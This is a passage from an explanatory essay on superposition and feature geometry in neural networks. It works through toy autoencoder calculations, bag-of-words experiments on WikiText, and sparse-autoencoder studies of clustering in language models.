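A better decoder would change little. With aligned directions, the activation is the same whichever feature appears alone, so no decoder can bring the loss below 0.5s. With opposite directions, a decoder could output values slightly above zero when the activation is zero, but this hardly helps if both features are usually absent. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always outputting 0 for the other gives a loss of b + 0.5s, which is always worse than alignment.

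The same overlap helps when both features are present, because it supplies half of the correct reading, and hurts when one is missing, because it produces a false reading of 1/2. How often each case occurs depends on the data.

### What interference does under projection

Prieto and colleagues derive the general case from the linear autoencoder. Its best bias has the same effect as subtracting each feature's mean before encoding and adding it back after decoding. The rest of the derivation can therefore omit the bias and let fᵢ stand for the value of feature i minus its mean.

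The reconstruction is then f̂ = Pf, where P = WᵀW is the Gram matrix. The best P is the orthogonal projection onto the top m principal components. It leaves any list of feature values in their subspace unchanged and removes any part perpendicular to that subspace. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) notes that a tied decoder with one hidden dimension loses nothing, because the best map is symmetric.

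In the earlier pentagon calculation, the tied linear decoder did worse than the untied one only because the feature directions had to have length 1. When the Gram matrix is a projection, the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to m, so they average m/d. Shrinking each direction's squared length from 1 to 2/5 makes the pentagon's Gram matrix a projection and lowers the error on uncorrelated features from 7.5 to 3, the minimum for any linear decoder.

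Now split the reading of feature i into signal and interference, and write Iᵢ for the interference and εᵢ = fᵢ − f̂ᵢ for the residual, the part of the feature that the reading misses:

f̂ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Iᵢ

Substituting f̂ᵢ = fᵢ − εᵢ and rearranging gives

Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ − εᵢ

If the centred data lie entirely in the top m components, the projection leaves them unchanged, so the residual is zero and the interference is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ. For example, a feature whose direction has a squared length of 0.3 gets 30% of its reading from its own signal and 70% from interference. When the feature's centred value is zero, the interference is also zero and doesn't need to be filtered out.

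When a binary feature is absent, its centred value is minus its mean. In terms of the original values, the interference on the absent feature is then the same for every input that lacks it, so the bias cancels the interference and the final reading is exactly 0.

Negative overlap can also help. Suppose every input contains either "heads" or "tails", with equal probability. When "heads" is present, the centred values are 0.5 for "heads" and −0.5 for "tails". With W = [1/√2, −1/√2], the overlap is −1/2, so the interference on "heads" is (−1/2) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The signal from "heads" itself adds another 0.25, giving the correct value of 0.5. The absence of "tails" is evidence for "heads", and the negative overlap turns that evidence into a higher reading.

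### Twelve features on a circle

In a larger example, also a direct calculation rather than one from the paper, interference does most of the work. Take twelve features with angles θᵢ spaced 30° apart, like the months on a clock face. Each input has an angle θ, which is equally likely to point anywhere, and feature i has the value

fᵢ = cos(θ − θᵢ)

All twelve values follow from two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, so the data lie in a plane. A network with two hidden dimensions can project onto that plane by giving feature i the direction

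wᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ)/√6

Each direction has squared length 1/6, and features i and j have an overlap of cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)/6. The twelve contributions sum to the activation √6 (cos θ, sin θ). Its inner product with wᵢ is cos(θ − θᵢ), which is exactly the correct value for feature i.

Each feature therefore supplies only 1/6 of its own reconstruction, and the other eleven supply the remaining 5/6. The next table breaks down the reading of feature 1 when the input's angle is θ₁, which makes the feature's true value 1.

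| Angle from feature 1 | Features | Value of each | Overlap with feature 1 | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (feature 1 itself) | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 30° | 2 | 0.866 | 0.144 | 0.250 |
| 60° | 2 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 90° | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 2 | −0.5 | −0.083 | 0.083 |
| 150° | 2 | −0.866 | −0.144 | 0.250 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | −0.167 | 0.167 |

Features on the far side of the circle have negative values and negative overlaps, so they also raise the reading. If the input's angle is instead 90° from θ₁, the true value of feature 1 is 0. Eight other features still contribute, four with about +0.07 each and four with about −0.07 each, so their contributions cancel.

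This reconstruction depends on the features keeping to their pattern. If feature 1 has the value 1 and all the others are zero, the network outputs 1/6 for feature 1 and 0.14 for each of its two neighbours. Such an input never occurs in these data, so the training loss does not penalise the error. On the standard account, by contrast, a feature should be easiest to read when no others are active. We can therefore tell the two kinds of interference apart by comparing a feature's reading in isolation with its reading in context. Prieto and colleagues do this for networks trained on text.

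### When the data only roughly fit

Real data rarely lie exactly in a few dimensions. More often, a few principal components account for most of the variance and a long tail of components accounts for the rest. The residual is then no longer zero, but its average squared size, summed over features, equals the total variance of the discarded components, so it is small when the tail accounts for little variance.

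We can see the effect by adding independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to each of the twelve features. Each feature now has a variance of 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from the shared angle. The data vary in all twelve directions, but the plane still contains the top two components, so the network recovers the variation that the features share and loses most of the noise. The other ten components have a variance of 0.1 each, so the total error is 1.0, or 0.083 per feature, and every feature has a recovery score of about 0.86.

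A short calculation shows when interference helps on balance in a linear autoencoder of this kind. The residual of a projection onto principal components is uncorrelated with the reading. It follows that when feature i rises by one unit, its reading rises on average by Rᵢ², the feature's recovery score. The feature's own signal accounts for ‖wᵢ‖² of that rise. Interference must account for the rest:

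average change in Iᵢ per unit of fᵢ = Rᵢ² − ‖wᵢ‖²

In the noisy circle, this difference is 0.86 − 0.17 = 0.69, so interference still accounts for most of the recovery score. For uncorrelated features, the difference is zero and interference only adds noise, as the standard account assumes. The squared lengths add up to m, so the average recovery score can exceed m/d only if some features benefit from interference.

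A ReLU is still useful when there is a residual. Prieto and colleagues point out that the residual can push the reading of an absent feature above zero, producing a false positive, or below zero, which is impossible for a binary feature. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove both kinds of error if they are small. The arrangement of the weights makes most of the interference helpful, and the ReLU removes some of the rest. The bias does the most harm when a feature is present in a context where interference adds little to its reading.

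The network learns its projection from training data, so interference will line up less well with the signal on new inputs whose correlations differ. The discarded variance can also still be large when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues think the correlated pairs in Elhage and colleagues' experiments merged because every principal component carried significant variance, so PCA made the two features in a pair indistinguishable.

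### Why small weights favour projection

A network with a ReLU could in principle filter interference instead of using it, but Prieto and colleagues argue that projection is favoured because it needs smaller weights. In a projection, the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to the trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries), which equals m. Filtering needs directions with a length of about 1, because a ReLU can remove unwanted interference but cannot restore a weak signal. The squared lengths then add up to roughly the number of stored features, which is d if the network stores them all. For the twelve features on a circle, the total is 2 with projection and 12 with filtering.

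Weight decay makes this difference matter. If training adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, the penalty is about λ(d − m) lower for projection than for filtering all d features. Projection then has the lower total loss whenever its additional reconstruction error is smaller than that reduction. In the two-feature example, the squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1 when they are aligned and 2 when they are opposite. With those lengths fixed, the condition for alignment relaxes from s < 4b to s < 4b + 2λ.

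Weight decay also affects which features a network stores. With the same penalty, a linear autoencoder drops any component whose variance is below λ/2, because storing it would increase the weight penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose ten features are each present on 1% of inputs, and λ = 0.05. If the features are independent, each forms a component with a variance of about 0.01, below the threshold of 0.025, and the network drops all ten. If they always occur together, they form a single component with a variance of about 0.1. The network keeps this component, slightly shrunk, and needs weights for only one direction instead of ten. A network can therefore store rare features in a shared direction even when it would drop each of them alone.

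A tight bottleneck has a similar effect because it limits filtering. With more than 2m features, some directions have to overlap positively. Projection works with any number of features, as long as m is large enough for the main components.

Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of width on synthetic data modelled on the months. For each input they picked one of twelve months, blurred it slightly into an angle, and switched each of twelve binary features on with a probability that was highest for months close to that angle. They then trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU at a range of widths:

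- **Fewer than six dimensions:** the ReLU network arranged the features in the circular pattern of the top principal components, much as the linear network did.
- **Six to ten dimensions:** the ReLU network gave up the circle and stored the features as opposite pairs, while the linear network went on adding principal components.
- **Twelve dimensions:** the features became perpendicular and the circle disappeared from the weights.

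Twelve features fit into opposite pairs only at a width of six or more, so the change came at the smallest width that allowed filtering. Results were similar for data built on a sphere or a figure of eight, where the two kinds of network agreed at widths of two and three dimensions and diverged at larger widths.

These data were less sparse than text. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, about four of the twelve features are present in a typical input, which makes filtering harder and favours projection. The experiment shows that a ReLU network can learn to use projection even though nothing requires it, but not how often this happens when features are rare. Prieto and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and that their analysis covers only tied autoencoders.

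### Is this still superposition?

The linear case uses the same mathematics as PCA, which is much older than the idea of superposition, so someone could object that the argument only renames PCA. If the data have no more independent directions of variation than the layer has dimensions, the layer is not storing more than it has room for. In the noiseless circle, for example, two numbers determine all twelve features.

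Prieto and colleagues accept the connection to PCA and suggest viewing PCA as a form of superposition in which correlated features reinforce one another. Their definition of superposition doesn't require features to be independent. In the circle example, the feature directions overlap, and a linear decoder still recovers every feature.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) defines a representation as being in superposition if it is a linear function of more features than it has dimensions, whether or not the features can be recovered. The circle also meets this definition, but the paper then assumes that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which rules out helpful interference. Recovery seems worth including in the definition, because otherwise any compression of a long list into a short one would count. A comment on *Alternative Models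 of Superposition* similarly argues that networks have to read features off with low error as well as store them.

Shi and colleagues offer two measures that help locate the disagreement. The packing degree is the number of features a decoder can recover per dimension. For the noiseless circle it is 12/2 = 6, which looks like a lot of superposition. The superposition benefit is how much lower the error is than with the best arrangement of perpendicular directions at the same width, when each arrangement has the best decoder of a given type.

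With linear decoders, overlap has no benefit in the noiseless circle. A network could store only the features at 0° and 90°, along perpendicular directions, and drop the other ten. An untied decoder can compute those ten as weighted sums of the two stored values, cos θ and sin θ. This works whenever the data lie exactly in m dimensions, because some m of the features always determine the rest. In that exact case, overlap helps a tied decoder and keeps weights small, but the objection is correct that it does not let the layer carry more information.

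Overlap does help once the noise is added. If the network stores only two of the twelve noisy features, it has to estimate the shared angle from those two, and their individual noise affects every reading. The lowest total error it can reach is about 1.83. With overlapping directions, all twelve features contribute to the estimate and their noise partly averages out, so the total error falls to the 1.0 found above. Overlap itself therefore reduces the error by about 0.83. The objection's premise no longer holds, because the data now have more independent directions of variation than the layer has dimensions. However, whether the features count as recovered depends on accepting a score of 0.86.

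Part of the dispute remains because the two sides can mean different things by "storing a feature". The standard account concerns features that can vary independently and how many sparse combinations of them a decoder can tell apart. Projection recovers features only in combinations that are likely in the data. It does not increase the number of independent quantities a layer can hold, so it is no evidence that the layer could handle the same features in an unusual combination. Calling both superposition is reasonable if one also says which inputs the recovery covers.

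### Do correlations explain where features sit?

Before this work, some researchers had argued that the superposition hypothesis lacked an account of how features are positioned. Jake Mendel made this case in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He imagined explaining a model's activations to someone by giving them a list of 100 million features found by a sparse autoencoder, each described in words, and telling them that each activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, whose placement does not matter as long as they are nearly perpendicular. He tested this explanation by asking whether the listener could use it to build an activation space that works as well as the model's own.

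Mendel thought that the listener would fail, even with perfect descriptions and no reconstruction error, because the positions carry information that the list leaves out. His main example was the directions for days of the week and months of the year, which lie on circles in the right order. He also pointed to UMAP plots, which place high-dimensional vectors on a page so that near neighbours stay close together. If the descriptions explained everything important, a plot of the feature directions should look like a random mess, but these plots contain a lot of meaningful structure.

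He thought researchers might need a separate explanation for each shape, a general theory of feature positions to add to superposition, or a new theory to replace superposition, and he gave substantial probability to the last. To show how a sparse autoencoder could succeed even if feature directions were not the basic units, he imagined a space in which the distance between two sentences reflects how much their meanings differ. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. A method that looks for clusters would find both groups, although the clusters are only a consequence of how the space is organised.

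Mendel expected meaningful positions to be everywhere. A co-author of the study that found the circles was more cautious in the comments on the post. The team had looked at about 2,000 clusters of features in the language model Mistral 7B, and only the days and the months had clearly interesting shapes, though the co-author said their method might have missed others.

Mendel's post also contains the most promising reply. He conceded that a more sophisticated explanation could specify the correlations between features, which might determine all the structure that matters. Scherlis, who had earlier worked on feature capacity, agreed with most of the post in a later review but objected that this concession was "giving the entire game away". He wrote that the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the feature directions themselves. Another commenter pointed out that pairwise correlations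 determine everything except an overall rotation.

The reply confuses two meanings of correlation. One is the inner products between feature directions, which make up the Gram matrix. These determine the directions up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space, so listing them describes the directions without explaining them. Correlations between feature values, which are a property of the data, can explain the directions, but only when combined with a rule for how training turns data into directions.

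The derivation above gives such a rule for the linear autoencoder. The covariances determine the principal components, the top m components determine P, and P determines the feature directions up to rotation or reflection. We can therefore predict the shape from the data before looking at the weights. This comes closest to Mendel's second outcome, in which a theory of feature positions is added to superposition. Prieto and colleagues conclude that circles and clusters are not necessarily evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because compressing features that each have their own direction can produce them.

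Mendel was also unsure whether a large table of correlations counts as something a person understands. A table for 100 million features would cover about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. PCA helps if a few components summarise a group of features, as two do for the circle, but much less if the group needs hundreds.

Once a network has a ReLU, correlations between feature values are also not enough to predict how the features will be arranged. In the synthetic experiment, the same data led to a circle at small widths and to opposite pairs at larger ones, so the prediction has to account for the width and, by the same reasoning, the strength of the weight decay. Pairwise correlations can also miss structure that a network finds. *A solvable high-dimensional model* describes data with a pattern that is absent from the covariances, so PCA cannot find it, but a non-linear autoencoder can. Even a rule that predicted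 every position correctly would explain only where the arrangement comes from. Mendel's further claim, that models probably use the arrangement in their computations, needs evidence from experiments on the models themselves.

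## Does helpful interference appear when a network compresses real text?

Prieto and colleagues chose the correlations themselves in the experiment with twelve synthetic months, where the ReLU autoencoder formed a circle only at small widths. A feature at the input's angle was present with a probability of about 0.95, one 60° away with 0.62, one 90° away with 0.12, and the one 180° away with 0.001.

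These data suited projection unusually well because a single angle produced every correlation and all features were equally common. In real text, some words are far more common than others, and their correlations come from many topics at once.

### A network that stores lists of words

Prieto and colleagues devised a setting they call bag-of-words superposition (BOWS) to study real correlations in data whose true features are known, as they are in the toy models. A bag of words lists which words occur in a passage and ignores their order. The features in BOWS are known because each one is the presence of one word.

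Their main dataset came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the text into records, each a line or a paragraph, removed common function words, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. Each run of 20 consecutive records became one sample, a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. This gave 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation. The network was the tied ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, at widths such as 200, 800 and 1,000.

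These samples contain many active features. WikiText-103 has about 103 million words in 1.8 million records, and a sample starts at almost every record, so a sample of 20 records averages over 1,100 words. Without repeats and function words, a typical sample probably still contains a few hundred different words from the vocabulary.

That is a lot for a ReLU to filter. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies binary features that occur independently and with equal probability. It proves that a tied ReLU decoder with a suitable bias very probably identifies exactly which features are present, as long as the expected number present is at most of order m/log d. The feature directions must also have low overlaps and nearly form a tight frame. For d = 10,000 features, ignoring constants, the limit is about 20 active features at width m =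 200 and about 90 at m = 800. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so exceeding this limit doesn't rule out filtering in BOWS. But the result suggests that a narrow BOWS network has to recover many words poorly, use their correlations, or both.

Neighbouring samples share 19 of their 20 records. If the samples were split randomly into training and validation sets, nearly every validation sample has close copies in the training set, so a good validation score is weak evidence of how the network would do on new text.

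### Clusters of related words

Prieto and colleagues plotted the learned word directions with UMAP and coloured the 4,000 most frequent words by category. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to generate the categories, then corrected them by hand. At a width of 200, the words formed distinct clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. A science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but came back when the researchers added weight decay. Two other methods of plotting high-dimensional data, t-SNE and PaCMAP, also produced clusters.

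The argument about small weights predicts the direction of both changes, since a narrow layer and a penalty on large weights each favour projection over filtering. However, the paper's evidence is visual, with no numerical measure of clustering, so it is hard to say how much of the structure disappeared at 800 or how much weight decay restored. UMAP can also make groups look more separate than they are.

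Compressing data about which words occur together should produce clusters. If we represent each word's presence across the dataset as a vector, then shift and scale it to have mean 0 and length 1, the squared distance between two words' vectors is 2(1 − R), where R is the correlation between them. Words that often share a passage are therefore already close together in the data, and PCA preserves these distances as well as it can in m dimensions. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier work showing that word2vec, a method for producing word embeddings, implicitly compresses a table of co-occurrence statistics. The new finding is that the ReLU autoencoder has similar structure, though it could in principle have spread its directions apart.

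A word's place in a cluster is also weak evidence that the network recovers it accurately. When Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words with a recovery score below 0.3, the clusters remained. They think the network projects less common words onto directions shared with related, more common ones. An astronomy term can then appear among other astronomy terms even though the network can barely distinguish passages that contain it from passages that contain only similar terms. Such words are not in superposition at any strict tolerance, because the definition requires recovery.

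### The circle of months

Month names have cyclic correlations in WikiText. "January" appears in the same passages as "February" and "December" more often than "August". When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the data columns for the twelve months, the first two components placed the months in a circle. They found the circle again when they applied PCA to the directions for the twelve months in a ReLU autoencoder of width 1,000. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they tend to accompany.

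A linear autoencoder should copy this pattern from the data. Its appearance in a network with a ReLU supports the claim that the network uses correlations. But a PCA plot doesn't show how strong the pattern is. Suppose the directions for the twelve months have squared lengths of 1.05, and each pair has an overlap of 0.05 times the cosine of the angle between the months on a clock face. Neighbouring months are then almost perpendicular, with a cosine of only about 0.04. The Gram matrix has two eigenvalues of 1.3, which belong to the circle, and ten eigenvalues of 1. A plot of the first two components would show a perfect circle, even though those components account for only about a fifth of the total squared length and the months barely affect one another's readings.

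Prieto and colleagues also tested whether the months are in linear superposition. A linear decoder they trained to recover the months scored 0.98, and no two month directions were perpendicular. These results meet their definition, which doesn't require the overlap to help. Twelve directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions can easily be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are, and an activation contains only months, a linear decoder can read every month exactly, however much the directions overlap, as it can with "cat" and "happy" in Garg and colleagues' example.

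If anything, the high score suggests that the network does not rely much on the circle to store the months. A plane can hold only two independent quantities, so if the network stored the months only in the circle's plane, a decoder could recover a passage's season but not which months it mentions. A passage may mention March but not April, so most of the information about individual months has to lie in other dimensions. The researchers' three-dimensional plots support this, since the months also rise and fall along a third component.

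The size of the months' overlaps is a better guide to how much they interfere. Prieto and colleagues tracked these overlaps as they widened the network, and did the same for the first ten Roman numerals. For each group of words, they took the square root of the sum of squared overlaps, which is zero when all the directions in the group are perpendicular. In narrow networks, both groups overlapped and were arranged in order. As the network widened, the months became nearly perpendicular first, while the numerals were still arranged in order.

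Frequency probably explains the difference. Months are common in Wikipedia, so storing each one accurately reduces the loss a lot, and they get their own dimensions at smaller widths. A network can therefore store some groups of words differently from others, and how it stores a given group can depend on the network's width.

### Words read alone and in context

The shapes that features form are indirect evidence that interference helps, because directions can overlap without improving any reading. Prieto and colleagues tested the readings directly by comparing how well the network reads a word on its own with how well it reads the same word in real validation samples. If interference were only noise, the network would read the word better on its own.

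The opposite happened for words connected with the Beatles. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had recovery scores above 0.5 on the validation samples, but near zero when each word appeared alone. The reading of "Beatles" was better in context than alone in 81% of the samples containing it. Since a reading near zero can hardly get worse, the network presumably failed to recover the word at all in the remaining 19%.

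Prieto and colleagues propose that the bias sets a threshold which the word's own signal cannot reach by itself. Related words in the sample add enough to the reading to carry it over the threshold. When the related words appear without "Beatles", they fall short of the threshold, and the ReLU outputs zero. The network thus uses the context as evidence and filters out the false positives that the same context would otherwise cause.

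These scores do not quite settle the matter, because context can raise a reading without carrying any information. Suppose a word's own signal is 0.5, the other words in every sample add 0.5 whether or not the word is there, and a bias of −0.5 cancels that constant amount. The word's reading is then 0 when it appears alone. In a real sample, its reading is 0.5 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, which for a rare word gives a recovery score of about 0.75. This hypothetical word matches both scores reported for "Beatles", although the interference on it is the same in every sample. Its reading is low in isolation only because the bias is set for inputs that have a context.

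What counts against this alternative is which words do the work. The researchers broke down the readings of several words into contributions from the rest of the sample, and the large contributions came from words that are evidence for the target:

| Word | Reading or score alone | Samples in which context improves the reading | Words that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beatles" | score near 0 | 81% | related words |
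| "Christmas" | reading of 0.2 | 81% | "December", "Day" |
| "mbar" (millibar) | worse than in context | all | "barometric", "inHg" (inches of mercury) |

The identical figures for "Beatles" and "Christmas" could be a coincidence or a slip in the paper.

The "Christmas" example also shows how the circle can be useful. The direction for "Christmas" lies near that of "December", so "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". But when all twelve months are present, as they might be in a table of rainfall, their contributions almost cancel, because months on the far side of the circle lower the reading. This is useful because a passage that names every month is not evidence for Christmas in particular.

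The network recovers a word less well when it appears in an unexpected context. "Christmas" is common enough to have a long direction, and its reading is always positive when the word is present, but the reading is smaller without the words that usually appear with it. The network cannot recover "mbar", a rarer word, at all in an unusual context. Vompa's worry about inputs like Christmas in July applies here, since a network that relies on typical combinations will do worst on atypical ones.

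These are the strongest results in the paper, but they cover only a handful of words, which the researchers selected. The researchers do not report how many of the 10,000 words benefit from context, or by how much on average. It would also help to compare how far the reading falls when only the related words are deleted from a sample with how far it falls when the same number of unrelated words are deleted. That would separate useful evidence from the constant contribution in the example above.

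### How many words need the ReLU?

Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a linear decoder can recover from a network of width 800. At a threshold of 0.5, they found 522 words in linear superposition, all among the most frequent, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 words presumably fell below the threshold with either decoder.

Their count does not show that overlap helps a linear decoder. The network has 800 dimensions, so it could have stored 800 words along perpendicular directions, and a linear decoder could have read them all perfectly. Instead, the linear decoder can read only 522 words, to within a loose tolerance. By Shi and colleagues' definition of packing degree, this is about 0.65 words per dimension, compared with about 5.7 when non-linear decoders are allowed. The most frequent words may be readable simply because each has a dimension nearly to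 itself.

At this width, then, most of the words that the network recovers depend on a non-linearity, but interference can still help them. A word can draw on its context and still need the ReLU to remove false positives, as "Beatles" appears to do. Either kind of superposition (linear or non-linear, depending on which decoder works) can occur with either kind of interference (helpful or harmful, depending on where the reading comes from).

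Prieto and colleagues varied the number of records in a sample and found that the autoencoder's output was more linear for longer passages, meaning that a linear probe could reproduce more of the output's variation from the activation. Although longer samples contained more active words, fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variance. The researchers conclude that longer passages strengthen the shared structure and so make helpful interference more effective.

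Lower sparsity could also make the output more linear. Longer samples have more active features, which makes filtering harder whether or not those features are correlated. Elhage and colleagues had already seen ReLU networks move towards the PCA solution as features became more common. Shuffling each word independently across samples could separate the two effects, because it would keep the word's frequency and destroy its correlations. If the output became just as linear on the shuffled data, correlation would not be the reason. Prieto and colleagues do not report such a control. Their measure also compares the probe with the autoencoder's output rather than with the true list of words, so a linear probe could score well by reproducing a poor reconstruction.

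### Other text and a small transformer

Prieto and colleagues repeated the main experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, again with 10,000 words but with ten records per sample and no overlap between samples. The word directions again formed clusters, and a circle appeared in both the data and the trained weights. The circle is made up of months according to the text, but days of the week according to the figure caption. Either way, the shapes are not peculiar to Wikipedia. The replication does not include the comparison of words alone and in context, so the more direct evidence still comes only from WikiText.

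They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on WikiText-103. They call it a two-layer transformer, though the architecture they describe has a single block of attention and feed-forward layers. It represented each of 16,000 words as a vector of 768 numbers and processed passages of up to 512 words. Its word vectors clustered by meaning, and the months formed an ordered circle in its output weights. They used a weight decay of 0.05, compared with 4 in one of the autoencoder experiments. The two settings may not be directly comparable, but the result suggests that the shapes do not require extreme weight decay.

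However, the transformer was trained to list, at each position, every word that had appeared so far, which is close to what the BOWS autoencoder does. A language model is trained to predict the next word, which doesn't require a complete list of earlier words, so it might discard a frequent word that doesn't help with prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the result holds in a different architecture, but it is much weaker evidence that the result would hold for a different task.

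Tied weights may matter even more. In a tied autoencoder, the surnames of the band's members can help reconstruct "Beatles" only if their directions overlap with the direction for "Beatles". With separate reading directions, a network could write all these words along perpendicular directions and still read "Beatles" partly from the surnames. The context would help just as much, but no cluster would appear in the feature directions. Language models generally write and read with different weights, so they may be able to use correlations without the geometry that BOWS produces. Prieto and colleagues list untied autoencoders as future work. The transformer does not fully test this either, because it used the same weights for its word vectors and its output.

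Words are also only a rough stand-in for a language model's features. A word is either in a passage or not, but a feature may be present to varying degrees, depend on word order, or represent something that no single word expresses.

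## Why do related concepts cluster in language models?

In language models, unlike in BOWS, much of the evidence that related features lie close together comes from the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

### Neighbours in learned dictionaries

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Many features came in groups. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. The researchers call this feature splitting. When they plotted the directions from all three dictionaries together with UMAP, the base64 features formed a tight cluster, as did those for Arabic script. Similar features had small angles between their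 directions.

The split features differed slightly from one another. Of the three base64 features, one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that encode readable text. Another feature, for "the" in mathematical prose, raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a more specific version in a larger dictionary raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Features could merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so the splitting did not form a neat tree. This complicates an idea in Mendel's Apollo Research post. He thought a tree of split features was the closest thing yet to a theory of feature positions, though too simple to explain circles.

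In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from halfway through the model. They found that the features with the highest cosine similarity to a given feature consistently shared its meaning or context. In Anthropic's summary of the work, the neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz Island, the governor of California, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. The neighbours of an "inner conflict" feature include features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and logical inconsistencies.

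### What a two-dimensional map can show

Both teams used UMAP to explore these neighbourhoods, but UMAP plots can turn very small differences into visible clusters. Roughly speaking, UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, often 15, and arranges the points on a page so that linked points are close together and the others are spread apart. Because it adjusts the scale around each point, the nearest neighbours count as close even when they are barely closer than the other points.

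Among 16,000 random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions, the 15 nearest neighbours of any direction have cosines of only about 0.07 to 0.09 with it, which makes them about 4% closer than a typical direction. UMAP still links them just as it would link neighbours with a cosine of 0.7. Purely random directions usually produce a shapeless cloud in a UMAP plot, but because of this linking, directions with even a slight tendency to group can appear as well-separated islands.

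A two-dimensional map also cannot preserve all the original distances. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far apart, while thousands of directions can be nearly equidistant in 2,000 dimensions. The map therefore shortens some distances and stretches others, which makes the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them unreliable. t-SNE maps have the same problem.

Cosine similarities avoid these problems because they are computed in the full space. We can compare the cosine similarity between two features with how often they are active together, then repeat the calculation on shuffled data to see how much agreement chance would produce.

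### Clusters at three scales

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, made this comparison for Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12, with an average of 41 active on each token (a word or part of a word). They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. For each pair of features, they calculated the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no quantities.

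They then grouped the features twice, once by phi coefficient and once by the cosine between their directions. Agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations higher than when the labels were shuffled. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction. On features it had not seen, it beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. When they divided the features into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English. With three groups, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

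These figures show that the relationship exists, but not that it is strong, because with 16,000 features even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. Neither control holds feature frequency fixed, so common features might lie near each other for reasons unrelated to meaning.

A more serious problem with using the result as evidence for helpful interference is that two features can often be active in the same block of 256 tokens but never on the same token. In code, for example, one might respond to the first line of a function and the other to its last line. Features can interfere only if they contribute to the same activation, and the model has a separate activation for each token, so overlap between these two could not help reconstruct either of them. Li and colleagues chose long blocks to find features that belong to the same kind of document, so their result connects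 geometry to topic more than to co-activation.

At a smaller scale, researchers looked for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". Their first search, among the dictionary directions, found mostly noise. They then searched the model's activations in an early layer, where irrelevant properties such as word length distorted the shapes. They removed these properties with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which labelled groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The differences between related words, such as a country and its capital, then formed much clearer clusters. Some of that improvement comes from the method itself, since it is designed to separate the groups it is given.

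At the largest scale, Li and colleagues examined the shape of the cloud of feature directions. In a perfectly round cloud, every principal component would have the same variance. In layer 12, the variance of the k-th component fell roughly as k to the power −0.47, so the hundredth component had about a ninth of the variance of the first. Near the beginning and end of the model, the exponent was about −0.25, so the hundredth component had about a third. The directions are therefore spread unevenly through the space, especially in the middle layers. Li and colleagues also report that the directions cluster most strongly in these layers, but they write in one caption that the clustering measure falls there, which by their own definition would mean weaker clustering.

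They say plainly that they have not explained why any of this structure forms.

### Categories and hierarchies

Kiho Park and colleagues (2025) started from named concepts rather than a learned dictionary. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe their reasoning. Moving a model's state along the direction for a concept should make the model more likely to express that concept, without changing unrelated properties. Changing a bird into a fish, for instance, should not change the probability that the thing is an animal. The part of "bird" that distinguishes it from other animals should therefore be perpendicular to "animal":

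⟨w_bird − w_animal, w_animal⟩ = 0

According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which summarises the same work, the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, typically a simplex. A simplex with three corners is a triangle, and one with four is a tetrahedron.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) extends these observations to human languages in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Three related languages formed a triangle, and four formed a tetrahedron. Each shape was roughly perpendicular to the direction for its language family, such as Germanic. Within a family, more similar languages were closer together.

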